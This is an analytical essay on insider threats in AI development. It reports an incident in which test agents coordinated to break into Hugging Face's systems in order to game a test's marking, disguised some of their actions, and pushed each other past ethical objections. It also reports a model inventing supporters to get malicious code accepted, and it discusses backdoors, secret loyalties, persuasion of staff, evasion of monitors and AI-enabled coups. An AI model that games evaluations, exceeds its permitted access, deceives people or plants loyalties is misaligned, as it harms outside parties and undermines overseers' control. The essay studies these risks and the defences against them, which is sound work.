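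Some of the agents' behaviour had no close parallel among human conspirators. Agents gave up their own chance of success so that others could learn from the result. One coordinating agent assigned work to hundreds of others. When an experiment was likely to end an agent's run, some agents recruited others that had little time left. Threats of punishment deter people partly because they fear for their own future. Such fear did little to restrain these agents, which often treated the group's success as a reason to sacrifice their own.

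Working together also made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even running for a long time. A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore underestimate what they can do together.

### A bad motive or a misjudged task

In the written reasoning that outside researchers examined, agents repeatedly noted that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical, before carrying on. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) earlier report, in July, that the AI did not know it was hacking and was simply completing a task. Among other early accounts, OpenAI said there was no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

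The agents do not seem to have wanted to hurt Hugging Face. (Words such as "wanted" and "believed" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote while working.) Most hoped to learn how the test was marked so that they could cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents had already used a shortcut to get the answer they needed, but wrongly believed that the marking system would reject it. OpenAI's version of the system did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved any score.

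The agents in this incident noticed the rule and broke it to pursue a goal the company had given them. This makes them different from a spy, whose loyalty to a foreign state conflicts with the employer's interests, and from a careless employee, who doesn't notice the rule. The closest case among those described earlier may be the managers at Y-12 who rigged mock attacks to score well.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the main cause was an impossible task with no acceptable way to give up, a company can give the model a way to do so, and OpenAI now rewards models in training for stopping or asking for help. Circumstances clearly mattered, because the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products. Clearer instructions would probably have done much less against a model that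 was hiding a loyalty to someone else.

If one agent in 50 would attack, 30,000 agents would include 600 attackers. A hundredfold reduction would leave six, which could still be too many. In July, a single agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

A few agents called the attack unethical and left. When another asked the group whether it could send a polite email to the owner of a dataset, one agent vetoed this as manipulation, yet the break-in continued. One agent stopped because it recognised that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but it resumed after another posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents adopted goals from one another too readily. A human recruiter could also exploit this weakness.

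### Who checked the evidence

The investigation itself shows how hard it is to get a second signature. The three researchers could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that these copies made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The researchers did not notice the copies lying, but were not confident that they would have. The FBI had a similar problem when it needed anthrax specialists to study the anthrax.

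The records were not entirely reliable either, because agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples the researchers found were small trials, apparently meant to fool the marking system rather than people, but more skilful changes would have been harder to see.

Human failures let the problem grow. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers handling a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant, and allowed the tests to resume once engineers had fixed the immediate fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. As in the Nidal Hasan case, different people had different parts of the evidence.

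### When a person corrupts the model

The flaws described so far were accidental, but an employee could also create one on purpose. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes between damaging a model so that it performs badly and subverting it so that it works for the attacker. A simple form of subversion, called a backdoor, makes the model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. A model with a *secret loyalty* would pursue somebody else's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. Its operator would believe it had 30,000 obedient workers when all of them were working for a rival, a foreign state or one ambitious executive.

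If an insider planted a secret loyalty in a model, every copy of the model would share it. Suppose 200 employees can alter the data or code that shapes a model, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of betraying the company in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 18 per cent. If one such insider in 20 managed to plant a loyalty that nobody found, the company would face about a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control of its whole AI workforce. The one in 20 is invented, since no one has a basis for estimating it, but the example shows why the people who can change a model may need closer supervision than those who can copy it.

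Backdoors are already possible. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence needed for a sophisticated secret loyalty. The events at Hugging Face are a reason to revisit that judgement, because agents there pursued a shared aim for days without human direction. But those agents also wrote down nearly everything they were doing, which an agent competent at hiding a secret loyalty would not do.

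Nobody has publicly shown that an employee planted a secret loyalty in a commercial model. But a successful one would be hard to find, so the lack of known cases is less reassuring than finding no files missing would be.

### When a model persuades a person

An AI system could also influence the people who work with it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes scenarios in which an AI system persuades a company's staff to weaken their control over it. In one, it wins over a senior security engineer, who helps take the weights out of the company. In another, a security analyst learns to ignore important alerts. A model with a secret loyalty could in principle use the same means to recruit people for whoever it serves, and it could talk patiently to every employee at once. There is no known case of this.

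In late July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 made a cruder attempt at persuasion. Without being told to, it tried to get a volunteer who maintained a piece of public software to accept malicious code. It invented supporters for the change and gave false reassurances to a user who asked questions. People noticed and the attempt failed, which is encouraging, but software volunteers have unusually good reasons to distrust strangers who offer them code. Employees may be less wary of an assistant they have worked with every day for a year.

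Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to assess five scenarios. The typical rating for four of them was "realistic" or higher, but the researchers disagreed widely about which was most dangerous. Those who gave low estimates thought that monitoring would catch the model, or that it could not sustain a plan across many conversations. Most who gave high estimates assumed that the model had already overcome these obstacles, so the two groups were partly answering different questions. Eight opinions are also too few to settle the matter. Clumsy persuasion might make a company safer, because an employee who notices it will trust the model less.

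### Using AI to find insiders

The same abilities can help defenders. Martin and Mercer suggest in their RUSI article that AI could search public records about job applicants and look for patterns that reveal insiders, whether human or AI. Searching for human insiders this way would face the same base-rate problem as polygraphs and background checks. A system that read every employee's messages would also have wider access than nearly any employee, so the company would have to treat it as a possible insider.

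Watching agents is easier in several ways. They have no private lives to intrude on, their actions pass through the company's computers, and many write out their reasoning before they act. False alarms also do much less harm. If a monitor wrongly flagged one agent in 1,000 each day, 30,000 agents would produce 30 false alarms a day, and two people could investigate them all at half an hour each. Pausing the flagged agents in the meantime wouldn't harm anybody's career, whereas suspending loyal employees who fail a polygraph would.

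OpenAI had monitors of this kind in July 2026 but was not running them on the tests in question. It calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. The next group of agents may do something OpenAI has not adjusted the monitor to catch. Monitoring also depends on agents continuing to write down what they intend. In July few agents tried to hide their reasoning, perhaps because they did not expect anyone to read it.

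OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A company could also give agents a way to report one another, which would cost less. Tips from colleagues and others have exposed many human spies, and some of the few agents that considered warning a human saw no way to do so. Nobody yet knows whether agents would use such a channel, or how many of their reports would be true.

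## The case for depending on many people

A leader who can't do without helpers has to keep them willing, and that protects people outside the project. The calculations so far leave out this benefit and include each extra helper only as an extra danger. An engineer told to do something criminal can refuse, ask why, or tell somebody. If the leader could do the same work alone, or with machines that always obeyed, nobody would be in a position to object.

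Suppose the head of an AI company wants to plant a secret loyalty in its next model, and needs the help of 20 engineers who would know about the plan. If each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to help or reporting the plan, and they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along with it is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If AI agents can replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 81 per cent. The head of the company is also an insider, but vetting and access controls are unlikely to stop him, because the people who run them report to him.

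Leaders choose their helpers and can pick the most loyal, which weakens this calculation just as it weakens the two-person rule. If each of the 20 helpers has only a 2 per cent chance of refusing or reporting, the plan goes ahead 67 per cent of the time even without AI.

### What AI would take away

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) observes that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. Stable democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An AI workforce could lack that loyalty. Its builders might train it to obey one person openly, or plant a secret loyalty in it. A few leaders might also keep the most capable models for themselves, giving them better hacking, planning and weapons design than any potential opponents.

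In one of their scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well, but managers argue successfully that this would reduce productivity. The system will carry out orders that the old engineers might have resisted, including an order to plant secret loyalties in the next generation of models. If the armed forces later buy those models, the leader of the company could control weapons without persuading any soldiers. Only part of the army would need to be automated, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

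Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that all of this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. They also don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. They want developers to train models to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups, secret loyalties or attempts to get around security. A model that reliably refused might be a better safeguard than 20 engineers, since engineers can be bribed or coerced by threats to their families.

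But if a leader found an argument or instruction that overcame one copy's refusal, it would probably work on every other copy too. Refusals can be fragile, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The leader might also be able to retrain a model that refused, which is harder to do with an engineer. Until AI refusals are much more dependable, replacing the engineers removes a check without adding an equally good one.

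Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in 2025 against developing the most capable AI in secret. He thought secrecy would make it easier to lose control of the AI and for a few people to use it to take power. A secret project can consult only the experts it has admitted. If they miss a flaw in their safety methods, researchers elsewhere can't point it out, and neither the public nor most of the government knows there is anything to question.

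A developer can be open about safety without giving up the lead over rivals that secrecy helps it keep. It can tell outsiders what its model can do, how it tested the model and what went wrong, while keeping the weights and training methods secret.

### The physicist who left Los Alamos

Staff can act as a check only if they are willing to use their position. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one, and he asked to leave. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

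Rotblat's departure did not slow the bomb. He later recalled that security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were false, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his example could not influence anyone. Security officers had mistaken a man with moral objections for a spy, while missing Klaus Fuchs and the other actual spies at the laboratory.

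Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. He thought that many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, that others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and that some feared for their careers. The largest group, in his view, was content to let other people decide how to use what they had made. These are one man's impressions, but the laboratory did carry on after the original reason for its work had disappeared.

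Some scientists objected through official channels in 1945. A committee advising on the bomb consulted a panel of four physicists, whose recommendations were not binding. Many other scientists disagreed with the panel about using the bomb against Japan. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites two of their appeals, the Franck Report and a petition organised by Leo Szilard. Neither changed the decision, and President Truman apparently never saw the petition.

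Most workers elsewhere in the Manhattan Project could not have objected to the bomb, because compartmentalisation kept them from learning that the project was building one. The policy reduced the number of possible objectors as well as possible spies.

### More than 1,100 signatures

AI company employees know a good deal about what they are building, and many have spoken in public. In July 2026 a group of them published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand and control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace that research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. Two years earlier, 13 current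 and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a letter asking for the right to warn about AI.

The number is impressive, but it is a small part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a rough count based on LinkedIn's staff figures.

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
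| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The statement is weak evidence that employees will resist their leaders, because some of the leaders signed it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. The signatories asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, but signing did not commit anyone to stop work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to dangerous AI development, thought the statement played down the danger. thezvi replied that it needed softer wording to get so many signatures, which is probably true.

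Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. They may have had many reasons, but their own employers supported the statement. An employee who disagreed with their employer would presumably be more reluctant to be identified.

Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that in another letter, hundreds of employees asked more of their companies, urging their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. This is closer to the check that Davidson and colleagues have in mind, since the employees knew about a particular use of their own work and so could object to it.

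One person can sometimes achieve more than a petition. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, publicly agreed with him. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), the response in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included some Republicans. The warning came soon after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, so it is hard to know how much of the response was due to Coxon. Unlike Rotblat, Coxon was free to explain why he was leaving.

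### Access for thieves and whistleblowers

An engineer who can read the results of a failed safety test can report them to a regulator or sell them to a competitor. If the company hides the results from most of its staff, those employees can do neither. Suppose everyone who sees evidence of serious wrongdoing has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, and everyone with access to the weights has a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing them in a given year. If all 500 employees have access to both the evidence and the weights, the chance that at least one reports the wrongdoing is 99.3 per cent, and the chance that at least one steals the weights that year is 39 per cent. If only twelve people have access to both, those chances fall to 11 per cent and 1.2 per cent.

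The company could instead let twelve people handle the weights and let all 500 read the safety results. The chance of theft would then be 1.2 per cent and the chance of a report 99.3 per cent. The second figure is too high, because people who see their colleagues keep quiet tend to keep quiet themselves, as most did at Los Alamos. Wide access to the results is also risky, since a detailed account of what a dangerous model can do might help a rival or a terrorist. Even so, the comparison is a good reason for a company to decide separately who can copy its model and who can see evidence about its safety.

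Monitoring creates a similar conflict. Software that flags an employee for copying unusual files may catch a thief, but it may also expose someone gathering evidence for a regulator. A protected reporting channel is meant to separate the two cases by specifying who may receive the information. An employee who can go to an authorised official is also less likely to confide in a recruiter posing as a journalist. But if employees think that managers will ignore a report or identify its author, they may go to the press or say nothing.

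### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or other violations, but an AI model can be dangerous without breaking any law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. This gap in the law left him with little protection, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

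Several governments have since passed laws aimed at AI developers. The law firms DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini compare the American laws, and METR (2026) summarises the main rules in the United States and the EU.

| Law | Status | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Bans retaliation against certain employees, who can sue; large developers need an anonymous internal channel |
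| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted | Similar, but employees can't sue under the new act itself |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Ban on retaliation began 1 October 2026 | Similar to California's; anonymous channels due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted | None for whistleblowers |
| European Union, AI Act | Enacted | Applies the EU's general whistleblower rules to reports that someone has broken the act |
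| US federal bill | Pending | Would protect current and former employees and contractors |

California's law has the widest influence because other states have copied it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments left it protecting fewer people than its supporters first proposed. The final version covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains servers and finds a falsified test may not be protected. The law also concentrates on catastrophes, such as one that kills or injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It protects employees who report to officials or to people with authority inside the company, but not an employee who goes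 to a newspaper after both have ignored the problem.

The EU's rules apply only to breaches of the AI Act, so they still don't cover dangers that are legal. They would probably also be of limited use to an engineer in San Francisco, who can be dismissed under American law.

The federal bill would close some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect employees who reported poor security or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public, as long as they reasonably believed the problem was real. According to AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers and supports the bill, it would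 also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep disclosures secret. A separate draft proposal in the Senate might weaken the state laws, because it would stop states from enforcing their own rules on certain AI risks (Reuters, in Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). It was unclear in September whether this would affect protections for staff.

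No law can make it easy to prove why someone lost their job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Other employees can't tell which account is true, and some will conclude that objecting is risky.

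### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think a project's vulnerability to sabotage can also protect the rest of the world. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would let a rival build AI capable of dominating everyone else, and that each could prevent it by sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expects others to wreck its project has less reason to race for dominance.

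The possible attacks escalate from spying and hidden sabotage to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. The hidden sabotage could include "well-placed or blackmailed insiders" tampering with a model or its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues think full protection is impractical. Burying a data centre deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still damage it. On this account, every large project's dependence on people a rival might recruit helps keep the peace.

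The threat works only if rivals can tell a bid for dominance from a harmless project. Suppose there are 20 large AI projects in a year, and only one is a bid for dominance. If a rival's intelligence service recognises such a bid 90 per cent of the time and wrongly suspects one harmless project in ten, it will on average suspect 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones. If the rival attacked every project it suspected, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but a suspicious government can misjudge even very good intelligence, as Lavrenti Beria did with the stolen British report on the bomb.

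The victim can also misread events. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without attacks, which helps a saboteur go unnoticed. For the same reason, a government might blame a rival for an ordinary software fault and retaliate. The researchers recognise this danger and recommend that states agree in advance on what each kind of attack means, open some projects to inspection and build data centres far from cities. These measures would help, but they require considerable cooperation between governments that are threatening to sabotage each other.

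Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, point out that the deterrent conflicts with ordinary security, because projects would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists yet open enough for rival states to watch and damage them. A company that reached SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, would therefore weaken the deterrent. They also warn that projects might become harder to detect if training no longer required many thousands of advanced chips, and they rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high.

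Hidden sabotage has another drawback when the target is AI. An attacker who corrupts training data to make a model less capable might instead make it less safe, and the developer might not find out before using it. A threat to attack a power supply openly is at least easier to interpret. Insiders seem the least suited to deterrence, because neither side can be sure what they have done.

### Oversight of a centralised project

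A government that took over the development of advanced AI could apply stricter security than any company, but it could also silence objections more easily. Hastings-Woodhouse considers how such a project might stay secure while still allowing dissent. She takes no position on whether the government should start one.

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan gives employees a channel for raising disagreements that managers must resolve. It is based on a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review a technical objection. In the AI project, employees could stay anonymous by having someone else present their case, and they could appeal against the result. Secret information would stay inside the project, but someone other than the employee's manager could judge the objection. American law may not yet protect people who use such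 channels, and contractors would have to show a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. She therefore suggests changing the law, for instance to protect people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

She would also let any technical employee halt a model's training immediately, much as Toyota lets production-line workers stop the line by pulling a cord. The employee would contact one designated person, who would stop the training. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it tried to dissuade them. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

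A saboteur could misuse this power, as Hastings-Woodhouse admits, but the damage would be limited. If 1,000 employees each caused one mistaken one-hour halt every five years, the project would lose about 200 hours a year, or 2.3 per cent of its time, plus the time needed to restart. A saboteur who stopped the training for an hour every week would waste another 0.6 per cent, and would have to explain each halt to senior staff. Letting many people stop work briefly and openly is fairly safe compared with letting them copy the weights or alter a safety test.

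A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would decide whether the project could continue. The project's teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to begin training a model, to use it internally or to give it more access. The board would have much more power than the advisory panel of four physicists in 1945. A separate audit team would check whether the project followed its own rules, and another group would estimate the risk at each stage.

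Davidson and colleagues see the greatest danger in the concentration of power in a government project. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves this outside the scope of her proposals, apart from limiting the board mostly to questions of technical safety. If the president can choose compliant board members, or if the project's leaders can keep information from them, the supermajority may offer little protection. She takes as a model the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The Senate must confirm its five members, and no more than three may belong to one party. These rules would make a loyal majority harder to assemble.

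Her safeguards also assume that technical employees will be there to notice a problem and halt the work. If AI agents replaced most of them, very few people would have the right to stop the work. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures that don't depend on a large staff, such as independent audits for secret loyalties, security that restricts even senior executives, and access for several outside institutions to the most capable models. Those institutions would have to use the models under controls, without receiving copies of the weights, or the risk of theft would return. A government could also require the project to keep enough people in each important part of the work to understand what the agents are doing, though this would make the project slower and give spies more people to recruit.
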